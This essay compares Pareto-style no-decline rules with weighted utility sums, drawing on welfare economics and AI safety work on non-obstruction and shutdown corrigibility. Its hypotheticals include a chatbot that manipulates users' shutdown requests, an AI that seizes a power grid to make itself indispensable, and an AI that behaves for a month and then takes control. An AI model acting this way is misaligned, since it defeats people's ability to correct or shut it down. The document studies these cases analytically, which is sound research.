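# Pareto improvement and weighted aggregate utility as criteria for choosing an AI's policy

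## The two criteria and what counts as a poor baseline

An AI system often acts for several parties at once. A video recommender, for example, affects viewers, video makers and the company that runs the site. An assistant with a single owner can face the same difficulty if it does not know which of several goals the owner has. In either case, the designers need a rule for choosing the system's behaviour when helping one person or goal sets back another. Writers on AI have drawn mostly on two. The first, from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is to allow only behaviour that leaves nobody worse off than under some point of comparison, called the baseline. The second, from utilitarian philosophy, is to multiply each person's utility by a weight, add the results and choose the behaviour with the highest total.

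Both criteria have been proposed for limiting an AI's side effects, for retraining models already in use, for AIs with several owners and for AI negotiators. How well the Pareto criterion works in any of these settings depends heavily on the baseline, which may be a bad outcome. Economists encountered this problem in the 1930s, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Policies, utilities and baselines

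A policy, in the sense that matters here, is a complete rule for what the AI does in each situation it may meet. It has nothing to do with government policy. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the number is higher for outcomes that a person prefers or that serve a possible goal better. Since an AI rarely knows exactly what its actions will lead to, the criteria compare policies by expected utility, the average over possible outcomes:

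Uᵢ(π) = Σ P(o | π) · uᵢ(o)

Here π is the policy, i labels the person or goal, uᵢ(o) is the utility of outcome o for that person or goal, and P(o | π) is the probability of o when the AI follows π. The sum runs over all outcomes. The utility functions that a criterion takes into account, numbered 1 to n, make up its goal set. (Some proposals put attainable utility in the place of Uᵢ: the expected utility someone could reach for a goal by pursuing it from here, with the AI behaving as it does.)

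A baseline supplies one number for each member of the goal set, b₁ to bₙ. Those numbers might be the utilities that would result if the AI were off, if it kept its present policy, or if talks between two parties failed. A policy passes the no-decline rule when

Uᵢ(π) ≥ bᵢ for every i

and it is a Pareto improvement on the baseline when, in addition, Uⱼ(π) > bⱼ for at least one j. The baseline passes its own no-decline rule, so an AI that can always fall back on the baseline can always comply by changing nothing.

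Pareto optimality is a different property, and its definition contains no baseline. A policy π is Pareto optimal when no available policy π′ has Uᵢ(π′) ≥ Uᵢ(π) for every i and a strictly higher value for at least one. The weighted criterion does without a baseline too. It picks the policy with the highest value of

S(π) = w₁U₁(π) + w₂U₂(π) + … + wₙUₙ(π)

where the weights w₁ to wₙ are fixed positive numbers. Someone could subtract the baseline utilities before adding, but this would lower every policy's total by the same amount and leave the ranking as it was.

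People have long confused these properties. HET Website's *The Paretian System*, an online history of welfare economics, recounts that Pareto congratulated himself on having shown that competitive markets maximize satisfaction, and that the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell criticized him for it. Wicksell pointed out that infinitely many allocations are Pareto optimal, including both the market outcome and the socially best outcome, and that nothing guarantees these two coincide. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, the British economist John Hicks (1939) added that a society can reach some optimal positions from a given start without making anyone worse off, but can reach many others, which are just as optimal, only by making some people worse off.

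### Four policies and three baselines

To distinguish the properties, suppose that an AI serves three goals, each scored from 0 to 10, and can follow one of four policies. The last three columns show the result of the no-decline rule from three different baselines.

| Policy | Scores | Total | From (1, 1, 1) | From (9, 1, 1) | From (8, 8, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 9, 2, 2 | 13 | passes | passes | fails |
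| X | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | passes | fails | passes |
| Y | 10, 3, 3 | 16 | passes | passes | fails |
| Z | 5, 10, 10 | 25 | passes | fails | fails |

Of the four policies, only W is not Pareto optimal, because Y scores higher than W on every goal. W is still a Pareto improvement on two of the baselines. X and Z are Pareto optimal, but neither is a Pareto improvement on the baseline (9, 1, 1).

The baseline (1, 1, 1) is low because every utility is far below what the AI could achieve. All four policies pass, including W, so the no-decline rule excludes none of them and the choice depends entirely on the selection rule, which picks one policy from those that pass. A designer who selects the highest total gets Z. One who selects the highest minimum utility, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, gets X, and one who cares mainly about the first goal gets Y. All three could truthfully say that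 the AI makes nobody worse off.

The baseline (9, 1, 1) is lopsided, with one utility near its maximum and the others low. Only W and Y pass the Pareto criterion from there, with totals of 13 and 16, against 24 for X and 25 for Z. X fails because it would lower the first utility by one point, although it would raise each of the other two from 1 to 8. This is the awkward case for the Pareto criterion. A baseline can meet the definition even if the person with the high utility got it unfairly, or if the goal with the high utility isn't the one that anybody really has.

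A common remedy is to tolerate a small loss. With a margin of 2 per cent of the baseline value, the floor for the first goal drops from 9 to 8.82, but X still fails and would need a margin of about 11 per cent to pass. A percentage margin also depends on where the utility scale has its zero, which is usually arbitrary. Adding 100 to every utility would represent the same preferences, but the first goal's baseline would then be 109 and X would give it 108, well within a 2 per cent margin.

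From the baseline (8, 8, 7), which is good for every goal, only X passes the no-decline rule. Z has a slightly higher total, but the rule excludes it because it lowers the first goal's score by three points. This is the result the rule's defenders hope for, though choosing X over Z gives up one point out of 25.

With equal weights, the weighted criterion selects Z in every column. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 it selects Y, which scores 8.6 against 8.0 for X, 7.6 for W and 6.0 for Z. Each policy scores the same on the second goal as on the third, so only the weight on the first goal matters. If that weight is a and the three weights add up to 1, X scores 8, Y scores 3 + 7a and Z scores 10 − 5a. Z scores highest when a is below 0.4, X when a is between 0.4 and about 0.71, and Y when a is above that. The weighted criterion's choice therefore depends on the weights instead of the baseline,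 and a designer can defend any of the three Pareto optimal policies by adjusting a.

Weights are hard to set even when people agree about who deserves what, because a utility function that represents someone's choices under uncertainty has no natural unit. Scoring the first goal from 0 to 80 and the others from 0 to 10, with equal weights, has the same effect as weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and Y wins. Rescaling doesn't affect the strict no-decline rule, because a loss remains a loss on any scale. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi derives a weighted sum from assumptions about rational choice under risk, but it doesn't determine the weights. Utilities can also be combined without adding them. Nash bargaining, for example, multiplies the parties' gains over a baseline.

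### How the weighted sum relates to Pareto optimality

A policy that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights is always Pareto optimal. Suppose π has the highest weighted total and some π′ is a Pareto improvement on it. Then every Uᵢ(π′) is at least as high as Uᵢ(π), and at least one is higher. Because the weights are positive, π′ has a higher weighted total than π, which contradicts the assumption. The result can fail if some weights are zero. If the second and third goals had weight zero, a policy scoring (10, 1, 1) would tie with Y at (10, 3, 3), although Y is better on both of those goals.

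The argument cannot establish how a policy compares with the baseline. Z maximises the equally weighted sum and is therefore Pareto optimal, but it scores three points lower on the first goal than a baseline of (8, 8, 7).

The converse can fail, because a policy can be Pareto optimal without being the best under any set of weights. If X scored (7, 6, 6) instead, none of the other policies would beat it on all three goals, so it would still be Pareto optimal among the four. Its weighted total would be 6 + a. To at least equal Y's total, a could be at most one half, and to at least equal Z's, a would have to be at least two thirds. No weight meets both conditions, so no weighted sum would pick this version of X.

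It sits in a dent in the set of achievable utilities. Mathematicians call a set convex when the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set, and a list of four separate policies is not convex. Randomising fills in the missing points. If the AI follows Y with probability p and Z otherwise, the expected utility for each goal is

p · Uᵢ(Y) + (1 − p) · Uᵢ(Z)

and as p runs from 0 to 1 these values trace the line from Z to Y. At p = 0.4 the mixture scores (7, 7.2, 7.2). That is a Pareto improvement on the altered X, which therefore stops being Pareto optimal once the AI may randomise, and the counterexample disappears.

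The converse holds whenever the achievable set is convex, so every Pareto optimal point maximizes some weighted sum of the goals. The points that beat a given Pareto optimal point on every goal form a convex region that does not overlap with the achievable set. A flat surface therefore fits between the two and touches the achievable set at the given point. The tilt of this surface gives the weights. Every achievable point lies on or below the surface, so none has a higher weighted sum than the given point. The weights cannot be negative, because the surface would then cut into the region of better points. Some may be zero when the achievable set has a smoothly curved edge, but an AI that mixes a finite number of policies can always find weights that are all positive.

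Randomising also reduces the effect of the lopsided baseline. With the original X at (8, 8, 8), a fair coin toss between X and Y has expected scores of (9, 5.5, 5.5). This passes from (9, 1, 1) with a total of 20, compared with 16 for Y alone, and no other mixture that passes has a higher total. However, it passes only in expectation, because half the time the coin selects X and the first goal ends up with 8. The mixture also ties with X and Y for the highest weighted sum when the first goal counts five times as much as each of the others. A designer who adopts the no-decline rule here and selects by total has therefore in effect given the first goal that extra weight, only because that goal started high.

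*Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) includes an application to recommendation data that suggests how large the loss from a spike can be. The paper studies policies that select each case with some probability, where each selection brings a private profit p and a change in public welfare w. The combined objective is (1 − α) times expected profit plus α times expected welfare, with α between 0 and 1. When p and w are known exactly, the best policy for a given α selects a case whenever (1 − α)p + αw is at least zero. The paper counts a policy as Pareto optimal unless an alternative is strictly better on both objectives, which is a looser standard than the usual one and allows α to be 0 or 1. As α rises, the best policies trace a curve with diminishing returns, so the first units of welfare cost the least profit.

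Using data on roughly 40,000 videos promoted by YouTube's recommendation algorithm, Rolf and colleagues found that balancing video quality and user engagement could raise average quality substantially for an almost negligible loss of engagement. If maximum engagement is the baseline, a strict no-decline rule forbids that trade-off. They also showed that errors in the predicted scores reduce the weighted total by no more than the weighted average size of the errors. Under a strict floor, however, a tiny estimation error can determine whether a policy exactly at the floor passes or fails.

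### The economists' dispute

Economists debated the same two criteria for judging reforms, with the status quo as the baseline. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins argued that science cannot compare one person's utility with another's, which ruled out adding utilities and left only the Pareto test. Roy Harrod replied in 1938 with the example of the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, the British restrictions on imported grain. Repeal helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners, so it failed the Pareto test, yet economists had long recommended it. Harrod wrote, in a passage that HET Website quotes, that if Robbins's point is pressed strictly, the economist as an adviser "is completely stultified".

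Hicks accepted the factual part of this. In a market economy, almost any policy change moves prices, which benefits one side of the market and harms the other, so no simple reform can pass the Pareto test. The test also leaves most pairs of situations unranked. In practice this favours the status quo, since a government that waits for a Pareto improvement will mostly do nothing. Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), endorsed the view of several colleagues that Pareto optimality cannot serve as a guide to social policy.

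Hicks thought weights were no better. He compared different people's preferences to thermometers that work on different principles. An investigator can combine the readings only by weighting them, and has no relevant reason to prefer any one set of weights, including equal weights, to another.

Earlier in 1939, Nicholas Kaldor had proposed getting around both obstacles by counting a reform as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, explains that Kaldor thought it was a political question whether the winners should actually pay, and that economists had no special authority on it. Hicks adopted the idea, and the test is now named after both. The test involves transfers of goods or money, not utility, so the scores in the four-policy example do not determine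 whether a move from (9, 1, 1) to X would pass. The move would pass if those who care about the second and third goals could give those who care about the first something worth at least a point to them and still gain.

An obvious objection is that compensation doesn't help the losers if it is never paid. Hicks conceded that uncompensated progress had "accumulated a roll of victims", and he urged economists to consider each reform together with a compensation scheme. Ian Little made the objection more sharply in 1950. He thought few people would say that a change had enriched the community if it made the poor poorer and the rich so much richer that they could compensate the poor, but would not.

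Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test has a logical flaw, because it can approve a change and then approve its reversal. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) gives a numerical example from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Two people own wheat and cotton, and both would rather have one unit of each than two units of either. In state A, Mr 1 has two units of wheat and Ms 2 has one of cotton. In state B, Mr 1 has one unit of wheat and Ms 2 has two of cotton.

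After a move from A to B, Ms 2 could give Mr 1 a unit of cotton. He would then hold one unit of each good, which he prefers to the two units of wheat he had in A, and she would still have one unit of cotton, as she did in A. The move therefore passes the test. After a move from B back to A, Mr 1 could give Ms 2 a unit of wheat. She would then hold one unit of each, which she prefers to the two units of cotton she had in B, and he would still have one unit of wheat, as he did in B. This move also passes, so the test ranks each state above the other.

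To repair the test, Scitovsky required that a change pass it and the reversal fail it. This removes the contradiction between two states, but William Gorman showed in 1955 that the test can still rank three states inconsistently. For example, G may beat D and D may beat F while G does not beat F. Paul Samuelson had already proposed a stricter condition in 1950. One situation beats another only if the combinations of utility that redistribution could achieve in the first lie entirely beyond those it could achieve in the second. That test is consistent, but it leaves many changes unranked, which was the original complaint against Pareto's.

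Just and colleagues think that critics have made far too much of the reversals. They prove that when production possibilities are fixed, a reversal can occur only if someone regards one of the goods as inferior, meaning that the person wants less of it as their income rises. For goods that aren't inferior, people ask at least as much to give up a change as they would pay to get it. So if the sum of what everyone would pay is positive, the sum of what they would ask is also positive, and no reversal occurs. New technology can also cause reversals, but only if it makes some combinations of goods possible and others impossible. They consider this a shortsighted way to describe choices that governments can usually scale up or down.

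Just and colleagues observe that both states in Coleman's example waste opportunities. If the land can grow either crop, A can become a state in which Mr 1 has a unit of each and Ms 2 a unit of cotton, and B one in which Mr 1 has a unit of wheat and Ms 2 a unit of each. Neither move between these improved states passes the test, so the contradiction disappears. But the test also cannot rank them, because one is better for Mr 1 and the other is better for Ms 2. They also point out that reversals disappear when the winners actually compensate the losers. The reform and the payment together are then an ordinary Pareto improvement on the status quo, so the person who was best off at the start keeps at least what he had.

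## An AI that must not make any human goal harder to reach

The economists took the status quo as their baseline. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner proposed a no-decline rule whose baseline is what a person could achieve if the AI stayed switched off. He called the rule non-obstruction. An AI satisfies it for a set of goals when switching it on makes none of those goals harder for the person to reach.

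Turner wanted to explain why people value corrigibility. In his usage, an AI is corrigible if it lets people modify its policy and doesn't manipulate them. He argued that people value this mostly because they want an AI that doesn't hinder whatever goals they turn out to have, and being able to correct the AI is one way to get that.

### On, off and the plan for each goal

Turner states the rule for a game between a person and an AI, laid out as a tree of moves. In his example, the person moves first and either turns the AI on or leaves it off. If the AI is off, the person chooses between two outcomes, donuts and dogs. If it is on, the AI chooses, and it can also bring about pancakes, which the person cannot do alone.

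A goal is a utility function over the endings. Turner calls this a payoff function and writes it as P. The function pol takes a goal and returns the policy the person would follow to pursue it. If P is the goal of painting walls blue, pol(P) is the person's best plan for doing so. That plan may be imperfect, because pol reflects how clever, well informed or easily fooled the person is.

The person's attainable utility V(P, s | π) is the expected payoff for P when play starts at point s, the AI follows policy π and the person follows pol(P). An AI is non-obstructive for a goal set S when

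V(P, on | π) ≥ V(P, off | π) for every P in S

This is the no-decline rule with the off-state values as the baseline, except that Turner would allow a very small decrease.

Some invented payoffs show what the rule requires. The last column gives the higher of the payoffs for donuts and dogs, since the person can choose either when the AI is off.

| Person's goal | Pancakes | Donuts | Dogs | AI off |
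|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly pancakes | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Mainly donuts | 3 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Mainly dogs | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

An AI that always makes pancakes helps the first goal but hurts the other two. One that always makes donuts fails only because it hurts the third goal, and one that always produces dogs fails because it hurts the first and second. Randomising doesn't help either, because the donut and dog goals both start at 10 and no lottery over the three endings gives both of them 10.

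Turner concedes that this tree is unfair to the AI. Once the AI is on, nothing it does can make the ending depend on what the person wants. But suppose the AI can also ask the person what to make and then make it. The person following pol(P) names a different ending for each goal, and the attainable utilities are 10, 10 and 10. The AI still has a single policy, fixed in advance, and it never has to work out which goal is the real one, because the goal affects the outcome through the person's behaviour. Even an AI that only handed back the choice between donuts and dogs would pass, with utilities of 6, 10 and 10.

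### One person with many possible goals

The rule covers more than one goal because Turner thinks people don't know their own objective, so engineers could not write down the right one even if they could align an AI perfectly with any objective they wrote down. He therefore wants an AI whose effects are acceptable for many goals its users might have.

Turner's test is easier to satisfy than a Pareto test across people. Each goal in it belongs to a separate hypothetical case where the person pursues only that goal, so returning control to the person serves every goal. When an AI affects several people, all their utilities result from the same course of events, and giving control to one person may take it away from another.

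The alternative is to give each goal a probability and maximise the weighted average payoff. Suppose the person in the table is 90 per cent likely to want mainly pancakes, with 5 per cent for each of the other goals. Switching on the AI that always makes pancakes then has an expected payoff of 9.4, against 6.4 for leaving it off, so switching it on satisfies the weighted criterion. But it violates non-obstruction, because a person who wanted dogs would be stuck with pancakes.

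The two criteria are still closely connected. Turner defines a person's power as their average ability to achieve goals drawn from some probability distribution. If an AI is non-obstructive for S, it cannot reduce that average for any distribution over S. Conversely, an AI that does not reduce the average for any distribution over S must be non-obstructive for S, because a distribution could put all its probability on a goal that the AI obstructs. A designer who accepted the weighted criterion but had no idea what the weights should be would therefore require non-obstruction if they wanted to be sure that switching the AI on would not make things worse.

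The choice of S still matters. Any AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever activates an AI, and Turner leaves such silly goals out of S. A designer may also want to leave out the goal of torturing people.

### The graph of attainable utility

Turner graphs the comparison with goals on the horizontal axis and the person's attainable utility on the vertical axis. One line shows the values with the AI off, which he draws nearly flat because he thinks people can make reasonable progress towards most goals if they try. A second line shows the values with the AI on. The AI is non-obstructive for every goal at which the second line is at least as high as the first.

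For a calculator the two lines almost coincide. Turner counts it as non-obstructive for the goals of painting cars green, hoarding pebbles and eating cake, and in 2020 he said the same of the AI systems of the time. A paperclip maximiser, the standard example of a hypothetical powerful AI with a trivial goal, produces a graph that Turner calls spiky, with a tall spike at paperclips and a line near zero for every other goal. He thinks that most policies that maximise a reward would produce spiky graphs, so a designer would have to place the spike exactly on the right goal.

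The height of the second line depends on the person as well as the AI. If people were far more intelligent than the paperclip maximiser, they could work around it and would lose little. An AI can also lower the line by exploiting human weaknesses. Turner imagines asking an AI to help him choose shoes and ending up with blue ones, whatever he wanted at the start. The AI has probably manipulated him, and it has obstructed most of the preferences he could have had. The definition covers this case without defining manipulation separately, because pol includes the person's susceptibility to it.

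Turner also describes an AI that nobody can correct but that greatly increases people's ability to pursue nearly any goal and then leaves the future to them. This AI passes because it raises the line for every goal. Turner thinks it would be odd to object to it for being incorrigible. He would still want to be able to correct a real system, because it is hard to know beforehand that an AI will have such benign effects.

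Corrigibility doesn't guarantee non-obstruction either. An AI might work so fast that people could not correct it in time, even if it did nothing to stop them. A dictator AI aligned with the values people held when they built it would obstruct most of the other goals they might later adopt.

Turner presents this as a way to analyse AI systems, not to build them. Nobody can write down pol for a real person, and the inequality concerns what would actually happen, whatever the AI intends or predicts.

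### What would happen with the AI off

The off-state baseline is somewhat indefinite because it depends on what people would do if the AI stayed off. One commenter pointed out that they might switch on a very similar AI, and then another if that one also failed to start. The values for on and off would then be almost the same. In the donut example, a person who responds to a broken pancake AI by starting an identical one gets pancakes either way, so the pancake AI no longer counts as obstructing anything.

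Turner replied that the off state should be interpreted reasonably, as what the designers could do if they tried to achieve their goals using their own power. He isn't tempted to imagine himself switching on similar AIs. This stipulation removes the regress, but it also means that the baseline is no longer a prediction of what would happen without the AI, since a company whose first model failed to start might well start a second.

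Turner himself raised the difficulty that an AI could kill everyone and still count as non-obstructive, if a hostile AI would soon have destroyed humanity had the first one stayed off. This is the most extreme case of a low baseline, since people could not have reached their goals anyway. Conversely, switching on a friendly AI might set off a nuclear bomb by a freak accident, and the AI would then count as obstructive. Turner accepts both results because he defines obstruction by actual impact instead of intent.

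He deals with the doomed world by limiting the time considered. When he gave the definition, he suggested about a year, short enough that no other transformative AI would have changed the world by then. In a later reply he suggested a month. Whether an AI passes can depend on which limit is used. If the hostile AI would arrive after six months and the present one kills everyone in the second week, the present AI fails under a one-month limit. It passes under a one-year limit if payoffs depend on the state of the world at the end. The drawback of a one-month limit is that an AI that behaves well for the first month and seizes control in the second would also pass.

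These replies deal with baselines that are bad for every goal. Joe Collman objected that the off-state line may itself have tall spikes, and the rule would then protect whichever goals happen to have them.

### The same rule in a causal diagram

In a comment on Turner's proposal, Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) tested this idea mathematically in a simpler setting, where the only question is whether an AI shuts down.

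The model is a causal diagram in which each variable can influence later ones. The AI makes a first decision, which may affect the human's request, H, where H = 0 is a request to shut down. It then makes a second decision, which affects whether it shuts down, S, which in turn affects the human's utility, U. S = 0 means that the AI and any subagents it has created have shut down.

The running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Half of its users value the conversation and half don't. If it keeps running, users who value the conversation get a utility of 1 and the others get −1. If it shuts down, everyone gets 0. Users ask it to shut down when they dislike the conversation, but manipulation reverses their requests. A chatbot that doesn't manipulate users and does what they ask achieves an average utility of 1/2. A chatbot that manipulates users and then does the opposite of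 what they ask achieves the same average, because the two reversals cancel out.

Carey and Everitt define non-obstruction as follows. A policy weakly outperforms shutdown when

E[U] ≥ E[U with S = 0]

where the right-hand side is the expected utility if something forced the AI to shut down after its first decision. The policy is non-obstructive for a list of alternative utility functions if it weakly outperforms shutdown under each one. Each utility function comes with a description of how the human's requests would change, and this does the work of pol.

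Turner, however, compares the AI with a world in which nobody switched it on. Here the baseline is shutdown after the AI has already acted, so the AI can lower its own baseline. For instance, an AI that first makes itself indispensable by taking over a power grid that fails without it can easily outperform shutdown while doing little good.

Carey and Everitt relate non-obstruction to three conditions:

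- Obedience: the AI would be certain to shut down if the human asked, even in situations where the human would not in fact ask.
- Vigilance: the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to do better with the AI off. They may also ask when it isn't necessary.
- Caution: the expected utility of shutting the AI down is at least zero, where zero stands for a neutral outcome.

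An AI is shutdown instructable, their version of corrigible, if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. They prove that such an AI gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. In situations where shutdown is better, a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient AI complies, so the human gets the shutdown utility. In all other situations, letting the AI continue is at least as good as shutdown. The overall expected utility is therefore at least that of always shutting down, which is at least zero because the AI is cautious.

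Even without caution, the same argument shows that the policy weakly outperforms shutdown. The argument also holds if the human's goals and behaviour change, provided that a human who was vigilant before the change remains vigilant. An AI that is obedient and ensures vigilance is therefore non-obstructive for all such changes.

Carey and Everitt's main theorem adds the converse, that an AI that is non-obstructive for all such changes must be obedient and ensure vigilance. To prove it, they take an AI that lacks one of these properties and construct a goal that it obstructs. If the human might fail to request a shutdown they need, the new utility function imposes a penalty for continuing in exactly those situations. If the AI would ignore a request in some situation, the human now makes that request and suffers a penalty when the AI disobeys. In both cases, a large enough penalty makes the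 outcome worse than shutdown would have been.

This partly confirms Dennis's suggestion, though it seems to conflict with Turner's view that an AI can be non-obstructive without being correctable. The conclusions differ because the theorem covers every utility function that leaves vigilance intact, including ones invented to penalize a single lapse, while Turner's rule covers only the goals the designer picks. His uncorrectable but empowering AI can therefore satisfy the rule if the designer leaves such goals out.

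One extra goal can determine whether the manipulative chatbot counts as obstructive. It is as useful as the honest one to users who care only about the conversation. For users who only want it to obey them, Carey and Everitt calculate a utility of −1, compared with 0 if it shuts down. They call the chatbot shutdown aligned because it shuts down whenever that would make the user better off, whether or not the user asks. They conclude that shutdown alignment doesn't ensure non-obstruction.

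Vigilance is the hard condition to meet in practice because it must hold with probability one. Both vigilance and caution also refer to the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who had that function could build an AI to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. They suggest approximations instead. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan to help the human judge it, and penalties on large or irreversible effects, such as attainable utility preservation, could promote caution. Nobody has shown that these approximations are close enough for the guarantees to hold.

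### Whether "not worse" is enough

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought non-obstruction was too weak a requirement, since even a rock meets it. He preferred to require that an AI be good rather than just not bad, and argued that an AI that tries to work out what people want and help them get it makes their lives better.

Turner agreed that an AI of that kind achieves more than non-obstruction, and said he had never meant otherwise. He proposed the inequality as a minimum for an AI that fails to empower people. Ideally, he would like an AI that is as helpful as possible for as many goals as possible. In his sketch, which resembles the AI that asks before it cooks, the person states a goal at each turn and the AI takes the best action for it. He expects a trade-off in practice between how much an AI helps and how many goals it leaves unobstructed.

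They disagreed more about corrigibility. Shah argued that people can keep correcting a slow-moving AI until it actively helps them, so corrigibility usually brings more than non-obstruction. He cited a formal model in which the ability to correct a slow-moving AI guarantees that the human can end up better off. Turner found such a result plausible but thought it might depend on how intelligent the human is and which goals are at stake. He said that if corrigibility means only that people can correct the AI without being manipulated, it gets them non-obstruction at best.

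A later paper, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), supports Turner's caution. It proves that, in a one-round game where the human can switch the AI off, a policy can meet the criteria for corrigibility and still have negative expected utility for the human, and a policy can be beneficial without being corrigible. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi brings back Carey and Everitt's conditions, but assumes that the human is vigilant rather than requiring the AI to ensure it. Shah's process of repeated correction also relies on people noticing what needs correcting.

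Other recent work draws more on the ideas behind non-obstruction than on the inequality itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines being in control as the ability to "set and get goals". Turner's attainable utility measures only the ability to get goals, because it takes each goal as given.

The most similar proposal is from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their AI has a model, much like pol, of how people would behave given each of many possible goals, and it forms no beliefs about which goals they actually have. For each goal, it estimates the probability that the person will attain it, discounted for delay. But it then aims to increase an overall score, which partly answers Shah's demand for an AI that does good. To score one person's power, Heitzig and Potham raise each of these probabilities to an exponent greater than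 1 (they favour 2) and take the base-2 logarithm of the sum.

A person who can be sure of attaining any one of four goals has a power of 2 bits, and a person who can attain only one has 0, so the score discourages an AI from leaving people with a single attainable goal, as a paperclip maximiser would. It can still reward making one goal harder to reach. Suppose an AI changes a person's chances of attaining two goals from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, without affecting any others. The score squares each probability before summing, so the two goals' contribution to the sum rises from 0.5 to 0.82 and the person's power goes up. An equally weighted sum of the plain probabilities would not change. Heitzig and Potham intend this preference for reliability, on the grounds that a choice between two certain outcomes gives a person more power than a choice between two coin tosses. If the person's chances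 were 0.5 each with the AI off, non-obstruction would forbid the change, because it lowers the chance of attaining the second goal to 0.1.

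## What the rule protects when people would have pursued the wrong goal

Joe Collman's objection to non-obstruction concerns a mistake that people could make without the AI. They might become very good at reshaping the world, mistake some goal for their own, and pursue it so hard that little is left for anything else. In his example, they build a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles and later regret it. Turner's rule compares what people achieve with the AI on to what they would have achieved with it off, so it forbids the AI from reducing this utopia.

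Collman argues that non-obstruction is a useful requirement if the off-state line on Turner's graph is fairly flat. The line probably isn't flat, because people left to themselves would serve some goals far better than others, and those goals appear as spikes. If a goal with a spike belongs to the protected set S, the rule preserves the top of the spike, because it allows only Pareto improvements. Collman concludes that an AI that preserves the spikes and improves a little on everything else is better than nothing, but that designers can and should aim higher.

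### How people could create a spike

Collman defended the claim about spikes by pointing to the usual reasons for worrying about advanced AI. Most people who worry about it expect humanity to become powerful, with or without this particular AI, and fear that humanity will choose the wrong target or miss the right one. Either error would leave a world that scores very well on a narrow group of goals and badly on the others. Collman thought there would be little to worry about if the off-state line were flat, with humanity equally weak at pursuing every goal.

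A spike outside S causes less trouble. If people would otherwise have built a paperclip maximiser, the rule sets no floor for paperclips, because maximising them is nobody's protected goal. The rule still sets floors for human goals, but these are so low that they exclude little except worlds even worse than one full of paperclips.

A spike inside S can form when people rule out goals too early. Suppose their real goal could be any of a broad group, but they convince themselves that it lies in a smaller one. They then ignore whatever matters only under the goals they have dismissed, which lets them serve the smaller group of goals better than if they had tried to serve the whole. Collman's example is something that is valuable, though not vital, under almost every goal people are still considering, and worthless under one. If they optimise hard for that one goal, they sacrifice the valuable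 thing and may find out afterwards that they wanted it.

One commenter suggested that all the goals in S might be about equally hard to specify. People would then do about equally well at whichever one they aimed for, and the line would be flat after all. Collman thought this would take a remarkable coincidence. People might aim at A, hit B by mistake and get 70 per cent of the best possible result for A. For the line to be flat, people who aimed at B and hit C would also have to get about 70 per cent of the best possible result for B, and so on for every goal in S.

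### Eleven goals and three policies

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how the rule treats a spike. Suppose S contains eleven goals, one of which is the hairstyle utopia, and people will build the utopia if the AI stays off, whatever their real goal is. Their attainable utility is then 100 if they truly want the utopia and 40 if they have any of the other ten goals. Under policy R, the AI helps people build a slightly better version of the utopia. Under policy B, it persuades them to hedge, and under policy C, it persuades them to hedge more.

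| Policy | Utopia | Each other goal | Equal-weight average | Strict rule | 2 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI off | 100 | 40 | 45.5 | passes | passes |
| R | 101 | 45 | 50.1 | passes | passes |
| B | 99 | 80 | 81.7 | fails | passes |
| C | 95 | 90 | 90.5 | fails | fails |

R is the only active policy that the strict rule allows. B would double the attainable utility of ten goals, but it fails because it lowers the eleventh's by one point. If the baseline had been 40 for every goal, all three policies would have passed.

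Collman put the complaint in terms of changes from the baseline. An AI that follows the rule prefers (+1, 0, …, 0) to (−1, +10, …, +10), and he thought giving an AI that preference was "asking for trouble". He would have said the same about almost any baseline, because he objected to requiring every improvement to be a Pareto improvement.

The weighted criterion prefers B to R unless the weights are extreme. Let a be the weight on the utopia, and let the other ten goals share the remaining 1 − a. R scores 101a + 45(1 − a) and B scores 99a + 80(1 − a), so R wins only if

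2a > 35(1 − a)

which means that a must be above 35/37, or about 95 per cent. For B to beat C, a must be above about 71 per cent. If the weights represent the probability that each goal is the real one, a designer would have to be almost certain that people want the hairstyle utopia before choosing R over B.

As in the four-policy example, randomising helps only in expectation. A fair coin toss between R and B scores 100 for the utopia and 62.5 for each of the others, so it passes when people switch the AI on. But Turner wanted the inequality to hold at every later point too, and it would fail as soon as the coin selected B.

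### Silence and lock-in

In the earlier example with pancakes, donuts and dogs, the AI could serve every goal by asking the person what to make, because people with different goals would give different answers. But in Collman's case, people who really want the utopia and people who only think they do follow the same plan, at least until some of its effects are permanent. The AI therefore can't warn one group without also warning the other.

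Collman imagined what a helpful AI would tell people who might want either of two goals. Their present plan is excellent for the first, a utopia, but only 40 per cent as good for the second. A different plan would be 99 per cent as good for the first goal and far better for the second. People who don't know which goal is theirs would have good reason to switch, but those whose real goal is the utopia would switch too and end up with 99 instead of 100. An AI that predicts this would break the strict rule by giving the advice. It could comply by saying nothing or by shutting itself off, leaving people to their mistake.

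The conditions that Carey and Everitt attach to corrigibility don't clearly prevent this silence. They name withholding information to avoid shutdown as one of the main kinds of manipulation to fear from a powerful AI, and argue that an AI cannot manipulate people this way if it is cautious and ensures that they are vigilant. In the eleven-goal case, however, shutting the AI down would not help anyone, because people would carry on with the utopia by themselves. R is better than shutdown for every goal, so a vigilant person has no reason to ask for shutdown. An AI that follows R in silence, and would shut down if asked, could therefore meet their conditions.

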